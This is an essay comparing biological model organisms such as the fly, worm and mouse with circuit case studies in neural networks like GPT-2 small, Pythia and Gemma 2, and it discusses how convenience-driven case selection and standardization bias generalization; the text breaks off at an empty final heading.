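# Generalizing from a few convenient cases: model organisms in biology and circuit case studies in neural networks

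## Two fields that learn from a few well-studied cases

A model organism is a species that many biologists study in depth, using shared strains and tools, to learn about other species as well. Examples include the fruit fly, the laboratory mouse and the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Much of what biologists know about heredity, development and how cells work came from a dozen or so such species. Biologists chose these species largely because they were cheap to keep and quick to breed.

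Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, now works in a similar way. Its researchers try to reverse-engineer artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, because the people who train these networks do not know in any detail how they work. The field has careful accounts of a few mechanisms in a few networks, and the best known of those networks are small and old. Researchers in both fields have to decide when a finding from a studied case holds for an unstudied one, and biologists have been arguing about that for far longer.

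### What makes a species a model organism

Many species used in experiments are not model organisms. The biologist Scott Gilbert studies how red-eared terrapins grow their shells because the animals turn soft tissue into bone, even though he calls them a "horrible system to use" for anyone who needs research material on a given day. The turtles suit his question, and his results don't need to apply to anything but turtles. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, place such animals in the broad class of experimental organisms and argue that model organisms are a special group within it.

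Model organisms differ from other experimental organisms partly in the resources that researchers have built around them. Researchers have bred a standard strain of each, confusingly called the "wild type", that varies as little as possible between generations, so two laboratories can work on nearly the same animal. They have also set up stock centres that send out strains, databases such as FlyBase and WormBase, and a custom of sharing data almost immediately. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that there are "worm people" and "mouse people" but no "pigeon people", even though pigeons are widely studied. The other difference is that researchers have broader aims for model organisms. They want their findings to hold for a wide range of other species, especially humans, and they want to understand the whole animal, from its genes to its ecology, whereas a physiologist studying a frog may care only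 about how lungs work.

The term is often used more loosely than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) includes any organism that researchers use to learn about some target, and treats standard strains and shared databases as signs of a more "complex" kind of model organism. The stricter sense is better for a comparison with neural networks, because the problems start with the shared strains and the broad claims.

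The closest thing to an official list of model organisms came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2000 it named eight: the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish, the frog *Xenopus*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a social amoeba and budding yeast. By 2007 it had added thale cress (a small weed), the chicken, the water flea and two more fungi, for a total of thirteen. An archived copy of NIH's *Model Organisms for Biomedical Research* from January 2009 lists the same thirteen.

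*E. coli* was never on that list, although the planners of the Human Genome Project had included it among their chosen species in 1990. *The unexhausted potential of E. coli* (Blount, 2015) describes this gut bacterium as the best understood organism there is. Biologists used it to work out how cells copy DNA and read the genetic code, and *A hundred spotlights on microbiology* counts twelve Nobel Prizes for work that relied on it.

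The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* became a model organism through the work of Thomas Hunt Morgan. He took it up early in the twentieth century because he could raise a new generation every ten to fourteen days in milk bottles stocked with bananas (Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, 2022, *Developmental genetics with model organisms*). He then used mutant flies to show that genes sit at particular places on chromosomes. Sydney Brenner chose *C. elegans* more deliberately. In the 1960s he searched for an animal with few cells that he could grow like a microbe, and settled on this worm, which is one millimetre long. The adult has 959 body cells, 302 of them neurons, and its nervous system was the first that anyone mapped down to single synapses, according to *Repurposing the Killing Machine*. The mouse, the only mammal of the three, is the usual stand-in for human physiology and disease, and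 geneticists have versatile tools for altering chosen genes in it.

### Neural networks, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by numbers called weights, adds up the results and, in the most common design, passes the sum on only if it is positive. The weights start out random, and during training a computer adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, until the network's outputs are good. No one writes the resulting procedure, and the network can work without anyone understanding it.

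Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to these numbers, and the model uses the final list at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. Most parts of a transformer work on one token at a time. The exception is the attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. The head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position, or "attends" to it. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

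A circuit is a small set of connected parts inside a network that together produce a particular behaviour. Papers differ in what they count as a part. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the programme, treats features as the parts and the weights between them as the connections. A feature is a property of the input to which a neuron or a combination of neurons responds. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses whole attention heads as the parts, which gives a coarser map. Two networks could therefore share a circuit on the coarse map and differ on the fine one.

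To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it (remove or neutralize it) and see what depends on it. The crude way is to set the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the output's usual average, so setting it to zero is itself a disturbance. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences. This removes whatever varies, such as which name a head was passing on, and keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that it was passing on a name.

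### Three celebrated circuits

The oldest of the three comes from an image classifier called InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each of these curve detectors has a preferred orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

Their circuit can be read from the weights. A curve detector takes input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer, across a five-by-five grid of positions. The weights from cruder detectors with a similar orientation are positive along an arc of the grid, where the pieces of a suitable curve would fall, and the weights from those with the opposite orientation are negative. The neuron thus adds up short pieces of curve that line up and subtracts pieces that run the wrong way. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for this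 account. The most convincing is that when they set the weights by hand to match it, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They left many small weights unexplained.

Induction heads occur in language models. Suppose that token A appears in a text, followed by B, and that A later appears again. An induction head makes B more likely as the next token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". Two heads in different layers do this together:

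1. A previous-token head writes, at each position, a record of the token just before it. The position of B now carries the information "A came before this".
2. When A appears again, the induction head computes a query that matches that record. It attends to B and copies it forward.

A and B can be any tokens, so this is a general rule rather than a store of memorized pairs. A single-layer transformer cannot carry it out because the second head needs the first head's output.

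In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads, which they had first described in two-layer networks, account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning here means that language models predict the later tokens of a text better than the early ones. The researchers analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. They called their evidence strong and causal for small networks made only of attention layers, but the evidence that induction heads account for most of the effect in large models was mainly correlational.

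Ablations in newer models have since added evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of every induction head to zero in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then had the models predict made-up sequences of tokens. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did far worse than before. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads made little or no difference, which partly addresses the worry that setting outputs to zero is itself disruptive. Still, the sequences were artificial, so the result is narrower than the claim about in-context learning in general.

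In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) instead studied a modified transformer on a minimal task, which let them prove that training keeps the weights within a 19-dimensional space. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the input length.

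The indirect-object circuit is the most elaborate of the three. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied how GPT-2 small picks the word that follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. A short procedure gives the answer: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

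At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where. *Induction heads* supply the same signal using *previous token heads*, which copy information about the first "John" to the word after it. At the final word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) read the signal from the second "John" and use it to change the queries of the three *name mover heads*, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy that name to the output. Two *negative name mover heads* make "Mary" less likely, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. The remaining eight are *backup name mover heads*, which normally do not copy the answer to the output but do so when the regular name movers are removed.

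The team found most of these heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence like the one above, but replaced a head's output along one chosen path with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped sharply, that path mattered.

The team found the backup heads while checking whether it had missed any name movers. It ablated all three known name movers at once and was surprised that the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing, since another part may have taken over its function.

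The account does well on some tests and badly on others. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name when Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps as large as 87% of the original preference. GPT-2 small evidently has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads do not cover. If the model works by detecting repeated names, as the circuit implies, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should push it toward "John", the wrong name. With such a sentence added, the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from under 1%, as predicted. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

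They also compared their work to research on model organisms, which leads to discoveries that matter beyond one species. AI safety researchers also use "model organism" to mean a network that they have trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Below, "planted-behaviour model" refers to such a network, and "model organism" always means a species.

### Convenient cases are not a random sample

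The NIH list includes thirteen of some nine million species. The small number alone would not prevent generalization, since a pollster can learn a lot about a country from a thousand randomly chosen people. But biologists did not choose the fly or the worm at random. They chose them for biological traits that suited them to the laboratory, and those traits may be correlated with others.

Thale cress, the standard laboratory plant, grows fast, fertilizes itself and has simple roots that are easy to image. But Alfred and Baldwin (2015) point out in *New opportunities at the wild frontier* that it doesn't form the partnership with soil fungi on which most land plants rely. Researchers therefore can't study that partnership in thale cress. Adding more fast-growing species like it would enlarge the sample without reducing the bias toward convenient plants.

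Circuit researchers choose their cases in much the same way. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a person can follow an algorithm that solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the same task in the same network four years later. It gives four reasons: a single token makes the answer easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, the network gets some of them wrong, and there is already a literature to compare with. These are good reasons to study a case, but they are no reason to think it is typical. If networks also do many things through mechanisms that nobody could describe in a few steps, a field that selects its cases this way will seldom find those mechanisms, so its successes are poor evidence of how common understandable ones are.

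InceptionV1 has tidy curve detectors, but it also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues called such mixed neurons a major challenge for their programme. A study of GPT-2 small is closer to a study of one animal than of one species, because it describes one set of trained weights, and a second training run from a different random start would have produced another.

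### The universality hypothesis

Living things share an evolutionary history, which gives biologists a reason to expect that many findings in one species will carry over to others. This shared history justifies treating one species as a sample of a larger group, though Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) add in *Model Organisms* that any particular claim still needs its own evidence. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod was less guarded, saying that "what is true for *E. coli* is true for the elephant" (quoted in *Keeping neurons in shape with fats*).

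Networks trained separately from scratch have no common ancestor, so instead of shared descent, interpretability researchers have the universality hypothesis, which says that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the last of three claims. They called all three speculative, and recalled that Theodor Schwann had also made three claims about cells in 1839, the third of which, on how cells form, was badly wrong. They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. It was mainly that curve detectors and one other simple kind of feature appeared repeatedly in image networks of different designs.

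Olah and colleagues, who had described their work as a kind of cell biology for neural networks, used a thought experiment to show what depends on the answer. They asked the reader to imagine a world in which every species had cells with a completely different set of proteins and organelles, the working parts of a cell. Biologists in that world might study only the cells of a few species that mattered to them, rather than cells in general. Similarly, if every animal had an unrelated anatomy, anatomists might study only humans and some livestock.

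Olah and colleagues think research on circuits could continue if the hypothesis turned out false, but it would have to take another form. If the hypothesis holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and recognize its entries in network after network. Starting with convenient cases would hardly matter, because for this purpose one network would be about as good as another. If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers would need to focus on a handful of networks that matter to society and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year". A circuit that took months to work out would lose most of its value once its network went out of use.

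Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate possibility, in which some lessons transfer between networks and researchers have to learn others afresh for each one. In that case, researchers can't tell from a thorough account of a circuit in GPT-2 small whether it applies to other networks, and they have to examine those networks to find out.

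## Choosing a convenient case and standardizing it

Whether a finding holds elsewhere depends partly on why researchers chose the case they studied and how they changed it afterwards. Biologists, for example, reshape a species once they have adopted it. Circuit researchers have both chosen and reshaped their cases within a few years.

### Krogh's principle

The best-known advice on choosing an animal comes from the Danish physiologist August Krogh. In *The Progress of Physiology* (1929), he said that many problems have "some animal of choice", or perhaps several, in which they are easiest to study. His example was a tortoise. Krogh's teacher, Christian Bohr, wanted to measure the gas exchange of each lung separately, and this tortoise's windpipe divides high in the neck, where he could reach both branches.

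Biologists now call this advice Krogh's principle. It helps them choose an animal in which a phenomenon is easy to study, but it gives no reason to think that the animal is typical. Bohr chose his animal for an unusual feature, a windpipe that divides in the neck. Krogh used tortoises and frogs to show that gases cross the lung by diffusion alone, and physiologists extended the result to mammals only later.

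In the same address, Krogh told his colleagues that they would reach a general physiology only by studying living functions "throughout the myriads of organisms". He suspected that physiologists didn't yet know most of the useful animals and would have to ask zoologists for help. Averof and Sinigaglia (2020), in *Introduction to emerging systems*, therefore read Krogh's principle as a call to study more species, although biologists now also use it to justify concentrating on a handful.

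### Brenner's search for a worm

Sydney Brenner wanted to find out how genes build a nervous system and how a nervous system produces behaviour. *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration* quotes his June 1963 letter to the head of his laboratory: "I would like to tame a small metazoan organism" (a many-celled animal). That October he sent the Medical Research Council a list of requirements, which Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard reproduce. The animal should have a short life cycle, grow easily in culture, be small enough to handle in large numbers, suit genetic analysis, and have so few cells that researchers could trace them all.

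Brenner also wanted a complete wiring diagram of the nervous system, which limited him to animals no more than about a millimetre long. Only an electron microscope can show synapses, and its field of view is so small that tracing a nervous system takes thousands of very thin slices. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts his search. The fruit fly was well suited to genetics but had some 100,000 neurons, and slime moulds had no neurons. Brenner read through the zoological literature, collected small invertebrates from ponds, and gave them to a technician, Nichol Thomson, to slice and photograph.

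*C. elegans* nearly failed the test. Thomson's first specimen happened to be a dauer larva, a survival form with an impenetrable skin, and the pictures were poor. The worm met the other requirements so well that Brenner asked him to try again, and an adult gave a clear image.

As Ankeny (2001) points out, Brenner chose the worm for its nervous system, and it then proved useful for studying many other biological processes. His reasons were good ones for his project, but they don't automatically apply to the others. They don't even apply to all research on nerves, since recording electrical signals from the worm's cells is hard because most of them are tiny and lie under a tough, pressurized skin.

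### Twenty criteria

"Convenience" covers many considerations, which Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues tried to separate in *How to choose your research organism* (2020). They began with more than 160 articles that cite Krogh's principle, added interviews, laboratory visits and historical studies, and arrived at twenty criteria in five clusters.

| Cluster | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Access | Ease of supply; access to the phenomenon; ethical considerations |
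| Tractability | Standardization; viability and durability; responsiveness to experiments; available methods; risks to researchers |
| Resourcing | Previous use; fit with existing theory; training required; databases and other information |
| Economies | Institutional support; cost; community support; emotional and cultural appeal |
| Promise | Commercial uses; value for comparisons; medical relevance; novelty |

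Some of the twenty criteria for choosing an organism are mundane. In 2019, Dietrich and colleagues found that the University of Michigan charged its researchers $0.44 a day to keep a mouse and $17.42 to keep a pig. American embryologists long relied on the leopard frog, although they could neither breed it in captivity nor keep it healthy for more than a few months. The African frog *Xenopus* resists disease and lays eggs all year. One shark biologist, asked in a survey why they chose sharks, answered "Because sharks are cool!" Most of the criteria do not bear directly on whether a finding will hold in another species.

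Researchers also adjust the question to suit the organism. Before submersibles existed, a biologist interested in how deep-sea fish hunt could study predation in freshwater fish instead. Dietrich and colleagues think such adjustments are common, though papers rarely mention them, because methods sections explain a study's logic and omit its history. Readers see an organism that fits the question and can't tell whether the researchers chose the organism or the question first.

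Biologists can also come up with reasons for choosing an organism after they have chosen it. Morgan's group discovered easily visible mutations in fruit flies after it had started working with them, so those mutations can't explain why he chose flies, though geneticists often cite them as a reason. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* (2026) asks biologists to state their practical reasons openly, as the first step in judging whether an organism suits a question.

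### How convenience biases the sample

Bolker (1995) argued in *Model systems in developmental biology* that convenience does the most harm when the traits that suit a species to the laboratory are linked to the biology under study. She described the usual laboratory species as a sample that was "not merely small, but biased", particularly toward species whose development is rapid and highly canalized, meaning that it reaches the same result despite differences in genes or surroundings.

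Biologists who study embryos want them to develop quickly, so that experiments finish sooner, and to look alike, so that abnormal ones stand out. Choosing species for these traits means choosing canalized ones, whose development varies little with their surroundings. But one of the main questions in the field is how far genes fix an animal's form and how far temperature or food can change it. A biologist who has worked only on canalized species will conclude that the surroundings matter little, partly because of the choice of species. Bolker thought this bias affected both the data biologists collected and which aspects of development they considered important.

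Brenner wanted an animal with few cells, and in the one he chose, *C. elegans*, those cells arise through almost the same sequence of divisions in every individual. His colleague John Sulston later used a laser to kill single cells in developing worms, to see whether neighbouring cells would change course. Most didn't, because their ancestry had already determined what they would become, but a few did, which meant that signals from neighbours mattered too. As Emmons notes, biologists now know that both mechanisms operate in all animals. But the worm is a poor guide to how often ancestry determines a cell's fate in other animals, because it develops the same cells every time.

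A biased sample can show that a mechanism exists while giving a misleading idea of how common it is. Some findings are free of this bias. *E. coli* divides quickly, but nobody has reason to think fast division changes how a cell reads the genetic code.

### The evening primrose and the hawkweed

Two plants from the early history of genetics show how badly the choice of a study organism can turn out. Hugo de Vries, a Dutch botanist, wanted to watch new species arise. By his own account he tried about a hundred wild species, and only one seemed to do what he wanted. This was an evening primrose, *Oenothera lamarckiana*, that grew as a weed in the Netherlands. It usually bred true, but occasionally it produced a plant of strikingly different size or leaf shape, and some of these also bred true. According to Oxford University Herbaria's *Oenothera species (Onagraceae)*, he called the new forms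 species because he was interested in the origin of species. From 1901 he argued that species in general arise in sudden jumps rather than through the gradual change Darwin had described.

The evening primrose passes on its chromosomes in an unusual way. In most plants, chromosomes line up in matching pairs before the plant makes pollen and egg cells, and each pair separates independently of the others, so the offspring receive new combinations. In many evening primroses, different chromosomes have exchanged pieces in the past, so each one now matches part of one neighbour and part of another, and they form a ring instead of pairs. When the cell divides, neighbouring chromosomes in the ring go to opposite sides, so the plant passes on one of two complete sets, α or β, as a block.

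When an αβ plant fertilizes itself, every surviving offspring is αβ, and so identical to its parent, as *A photosynthesis operon in the chloroplast genome drives speciation in evening primroses* describes. The α and β sets carry lethal factors that eliminate αα and ββ offspring. Without these factors, one would expect αα, αβ and ββ offspring in a ratio of 1:2:1.

De Vries's evening primroses looked like a pure strain but were permanent hybrids. When their chromosomes sorted incorrectly, many traits could change at once. *Gigas*, one of his new species, had twice the normal number of chromosomes, and another had a single extra one. Most of his variants came from such accidents and not from changes in particular genes, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Hugo de Vries (1848-1935)*, which concludes that he had the right idea for the wrong reasons. Genes do mutate, but evening primroses were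 poor evidence about how species usually form. *Migration of repetitive DNAs during evolution of the permanent translocation heterozygosity* describes plants with this chromosome system as rare.

Some botanists at the time suspected that the plant was a hybrid, and one of them, Bradley Davis, tried to recreate it by crossing two other species. De Vries replied that even a perfect lookalike would prove nothing unless it also mutated as often. In *The coefficient of mutation in Oenothera biennis L* (1915), he still presented evening primroses as material for studying "the laws which govern the origin of living forms". According to *Growing evening primroses (Oenothera)*, they later became a valuable research plant, but largely for studying inheritance that departs from the usual rules.

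Gregor Mendel chose peas with great care in the 1850s. Seed shops sold varieties that differed in clear-cut traits and bred true, the hybrids were fertile, and the plants were easy to grow. When he crossed two varieties, the hybrids all looked alike, and their offspring varied in regular proportions. He thought experiments on other plants were needed to confirm this, but he expected the same result because he considered it beyond question that all life shares one plan of development.

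Mendel then spent several years crossing hawkweeds, relatives of the dandelion whose tiny florets are very hard to work on. The results, which he published in 1870, were the reverse of those from peas. Hybrids from a single cross differed from one another, and the offspring of each hybrid all looked like their parent. Mendel died in 1884 without an explanation. In 1903 two Danish botanists, Carl Ostenfeld and Christen Raunkiær, sliced the tops off unopened hawkweed flower heads, removing the parts needed for pollination, and the plants still set seed. Many hawkweeds make seeds without fertilization, so the offspring are copies of the mother. The first-generation hybrids varied because the parent plants, unlike the peas, were not pure varieties. They carried hidden differences that copying had preserved and that appeared in the rare sexual cross.

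De Vries drew a general law from an unusual plant. Mendel tested a law that holds very widely on another unusual plant, and the results seemed to contradict it. A single additional species can therefore suggest a false law or cast doubt on a sound one. Geneticists look for plants that breed true, and both of these did, but because of a peculiarity in the process the two men were trying to understand.

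### Standardization and repertoires

After choosing a species, biologists start to change it, as the historian Hopwood remarks of embryologists. The most important change is removing variation. To make an inbred strain of mice, breeders mate brothers with sisters for at least twenty generations, until almost every gene comes in two identical copies and the animals are nearly as alike as identical twins. Breeders don't need to arrange such matings for *C. elegans*, because most of the worms fertilize themselves. Laboratories can also freeze a strain of the worms and thaw it years later.

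When animals are this similar, a difference between treated and untreated groups probably comes from the treatment. Biologists standardize the surroundings too. Fly researchers agreed on the size of their bottles, the recipe for fly food and the material of the stoppers, and they shared these details in a newsletter. Newcomers could therefore start work without solving these problems again.

Ankeny and Leonelli call the whole arrangement, including the stock centres and databases, a "repertoire", meaning the material and social conditions that allow a short-term collaboration to grow into a stable research community. A repertoire includes features of the organism, such as its size and life cycle. It also includes community habits, such as sharing strains and data freely, and outside support, such as long-term government funding. Ankeny and Leonelli argue that these parts work only in combination,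 and that model organisms would have lost much of their appeal without skilful management of the stock centres and databases. Planarian flatworms and axolotls, a kind of salamander, are common in laboratories but lack a full repertoire, so on this view they are not model organisms.

A species' success as a model organism is weak evidence that it is typical, because good results attract researchers, who build tools that lead to more results. Dietrich and colleagues quote the physiologist Warren Burggren's complaint that some animals "corner the market", so that biologists stop exploring better candidates. Gallant (2025) similarly argues that databases, tested protocols and networks of colleagues discourage people from trying an organism that might suit their question better. Funding may add to the effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an internal NIH study found that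 applications using model organisms won grants more often than NIH applications in general.

However, the complaint doesn't seem to hold for biology as a whole. The encyclopedia also discusses a sample of 817,239 publications, in which the share using the main model organisms fell from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. Particular fields may still concentrate much more heavily on a few organisms.

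### What standardization costs

A standard strain keeps evolving in the laboratory. Almost all worm researchers use N2, a strain of *C. elegans* that descends from worms collected in Bristol, England, in 1951. It lived in laboratory cultures for many years before anyone froze a stock. In 1998 Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann reported that N2 worms feed alone, while many wild strains gather in clumps. They traced the difference to one amino acid in a receptor called NPR-1 and took it for natural variation between wild populations.

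In 2009 Bargmann, Patrick McGrath and colleagues found that the version in N2, which biologists had been calling the wild type, had arisen in the laboratory. A sister culture from the same Bristol stock, which another laboratory had kept separately, still had the version found in wild worms. The mutation also alters how worms respond to oxygen and carbon dioxide, and later work found that it helps them grow and reproduce in the laboratory.

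Standardizing the animals' surroundings creates a different difficulty. In 1999 John Crabbe and two colleagues tested the same strains of mice in three laboratories, using six tests of behaviour. They matched the equipment, the procedures and many details of housing, but the results differed systematically between laboratories. For some tests, even the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory. A laboratory that keeps everything constant gets a precise answer for its own conditions, but conditions elsewhere are slightly different, so another laboratory may get a different answer that is just as precise.

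Some researchers therefore proposed varying the conditions on purpose. Helene Richter and colleagues published a test of this idea in 2011. Each of six laboratories ordered 64 female mice from two inbred strains and compared the strains in five common behavioural tests. Each laboratory kept conditions as uniform as possible in one design and varied the age of the mice and the furnishing of their cages in the other. The laboratories' results tended to agree better under the second design, but the effect was too weak to make up for the large differences between laboratories. Age and cage furnishing were evidently not the main causes of those differences.

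Using several laboratories also captures the unknown differences. In 2018 Bernhard Voelkl and colleagues ran simulations based on 440 animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. They measured how often a study's margin of error included the true effect. Spreading the same number of animals over two to four laboratories instead of one raised that rate by up to 42 percentage points. Adding more animals in one laboratory lowered the rate, because it narrowed the margin around a value peculiar to that laboratory.

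According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, researchers typically standardize a model organism strictly in the early years of its use, then start to bring variation back, for example by giving laboratory mice natural microbes.

### GPT-2 small, Pythia and Gemma

Three families of language models became the standard subjects of circuit research, and the criteria of Dietrich and colleagues explain most of their appeal. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, which anyone can download. It is small enough to run on a laptop but can write grammatical English. Many of the larger models that followed it were available only through paid services that hid their inner workings. After the indirect-object study of 2022, GPT-2 small also had the advantage of previous use, because researchers could test new methods on a circuit that others had already described.

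Pythia is more like Brenner's worm, since its makers designed it for research. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released it in 2023 as a set of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained every size on the same kind of text in the same order and published 154 saved versions, or checkpoints, from each run. Researchers can use the checkpoints to see when a circuit forms, much as Sulston followed the worm's cells from the egg onward.

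Researchers choose Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 mostly because of the tools available for it. In 2024 the company released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the model under the name Gemma Scope. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, which makes the activity easier to interpret when single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Training that many takes more computing power than most university groups have. A group that wants to trace circuits through features rather than whole attention heads therefore has a strong reason to pick Gemma 2, whether or not it is typical.

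The field has acquired other parts of a repertoire, including shared software and a public database. TransformerLens, a software library that Neel Nanda released in 2022, uses the same names for corresponding parts of many models and lets users read or change the activity in each part. Neuronpedia, a public website roughly comparable to the fly database FlyBase, lets people look up network features that others have studied.

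These tools make switching to another case much easier than it is in biology. A marine biologist quoted by Dietrich and colleagues says that with each new animal "we have to start all over again", from finding out when it breeds to working out how to film its embryos. With TransformerLens, researchers may only have to change the model's name in the code to repeat an ablation in a second network. Interpreting the result still takes work, and they have to train new sparse autoencoders for every network. Researchers therefore have less reason to stay with the standard networks when they study attention heads than when they study features.

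### One checkpoint as one inbred animal

Everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same 124 million parameters, a uniformity no mouse breeder has achieved. This makes results easy to repeat, and if two groups disagree about what an attention head does, the disagreement can't come from differences between their copies of the model.

But standardizing on GPT-2 small also means that all of these groups are studying one individual. The indirect-object study ran 100,000 sentences through the model, which was in effect testing one animal 100,000 times. The sample of sentences was large, but it came from only one network, and other training runs may produce other circuits.

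Brenner's team assembled the worm's wiring diagram from several animals. No set of slices covered the whole nervous system, but the cells and connections were so similar from worm to worm that the team could match them where the sets overlapped and join the pieces. Circuit researchers can't match parts of different networks by position, because the tenth head in a layer of one network has no particular relation to the tenth head in the same layer of another. They have to identify the parts of each network from scratch before they can compare anything.

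A standard network can also have its own equivalent of the N2 mutation. A possible example is the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the usual name movers are missing. OpenAI trained the model with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could easily lead it to develop backups. Researchers could not tell from GPT-2 small alone whether backup was common in language models or a result of this training method. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights that had been trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for it, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

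The mouse trials suggest how to divide a limited amount of analysis. Rewording the test sentences is like changing the cages, which is worthwhile but varies only what the researcher has thought of. Separately trained networks are more like separate laboratories, because they also differ in ways nobody has listed. If the comparison holds, a team would learn more about language models by analysing three networks with a third of the sentences each than by analysing one network with all of them.

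### Which circuits reach publication

Researchers choose the behaviour as well as the network, and they prefer tasks that a simple algorithm could solve. If the analysis still produces a complicated circuit, they may well drop the project or fail to get it published. Compactness in circuits is therefore like canalization in embryos. It makes a case easy to study, and it is also one of the properties researchers want to learn about.

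To see how strong the effect could be, suppose a network has 1,000 behaviours, 300 of which depend on compact circuits that a person could follow. Suppose also that researchers study and publish 60% of those 300 but only 5% of the rest.

| Invented figures | Compact | Not compact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours in the network | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Share published | 60% | 5% | |
| Published circuits | 180 | 35 | 215 |

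Of the 215 published circuits, 180 (84%) are compact, compared with 30% across all the behaviours. Even if every paper is correct, a reader who took them as a fair sample would greatly overestimate how common compact circuits are in the network.

More papers of the same kind would not help. With ten times as many behaviours and the same two publication rates, the published share would still be 84%. The published share also changes little with the true share. If the true share of behaviours with compact circuits doubled to 60%, the published share would rise only from 84% to 95%.

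In principle, a reader could correct for this. In the example, a compact circuit is twelve times as likely to be published as another kind, so the ratio of compact to other circuits in print (180 to 35) is twelve times the ratio in the network (300 to 700). Dividing the published ratio by twelve gives the ratio in the network. For real networks, nobody knows what number to divide by, because researchers seldom report the behaviours they tried and gave up on.

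A much smaller study could do better if it avoided the filter. Suppose a team drew 50 of the 1,000 behaviours at random, before knowing which were tractable, and reported the result of every attempt. It would expect to find about 15 compact circuits. Its estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either side of 30%, but it would be far closer to the truth than the 84% from more than four times as many published circuits.

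## Saying what is supposed to hold elsewhere

The claim that a finding "generalizes" is ambiguous, even when a team draws its networks and behaviours at random. It might mean that other networks contain the same circuit, or only that they solve the task by the same procedure. Those other networks might be retrained copies of one model or every transformer. These claims need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

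### Scope and target

Ankeny and Leonelli divide such a claim into two parts. The representational target is the phenomenon researchers hope to learn about from the case they study. The representational scope is the range of other organisms to which they extend the finding. Their example is the frog, which Marcello Malpighi was already using in the late 1600s. Frog lungs are much simpler than mammal lungs but look similar and have a comparable basic structure. When a physiologist uses frogs to find out how mammals breathe, respiration is the target and mammals are the scope.

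The scope of a study can be narrow, as when biologists study the tammar wallaby to learn about reproduction in kangaroos and other marsupials. It can also turn out to be very wide. Brenner, Sulston, Robert Horvitz and others identified genes in *C. elegans* that control programmed cell death, the process by which an organism disposes of its own cells. Biologists later found corresponding genes in humans, and the same basic features of the process in both plants and animals. Not everything about the worm generalizes this widely, and its nearly invariable sequence of cell divisions has a much narrower scope.

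Researchers often assume a scope before they have evidence for it, which Ankeny and Leonelli compare to a promissory note. In their 2020 book, they argue that model organisms are distinctive because researchers aim for both a wide scope and a wide target. They also quote a paraphrase of a remark by the biologist Charles Kimmel: "the fish is a frog … is a chicken … is a mouse". Taken literally, the remark limits neither the target nor the scope, so almost any difference between a fish and a mouse would refute it.

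### Exemplars and surrogates

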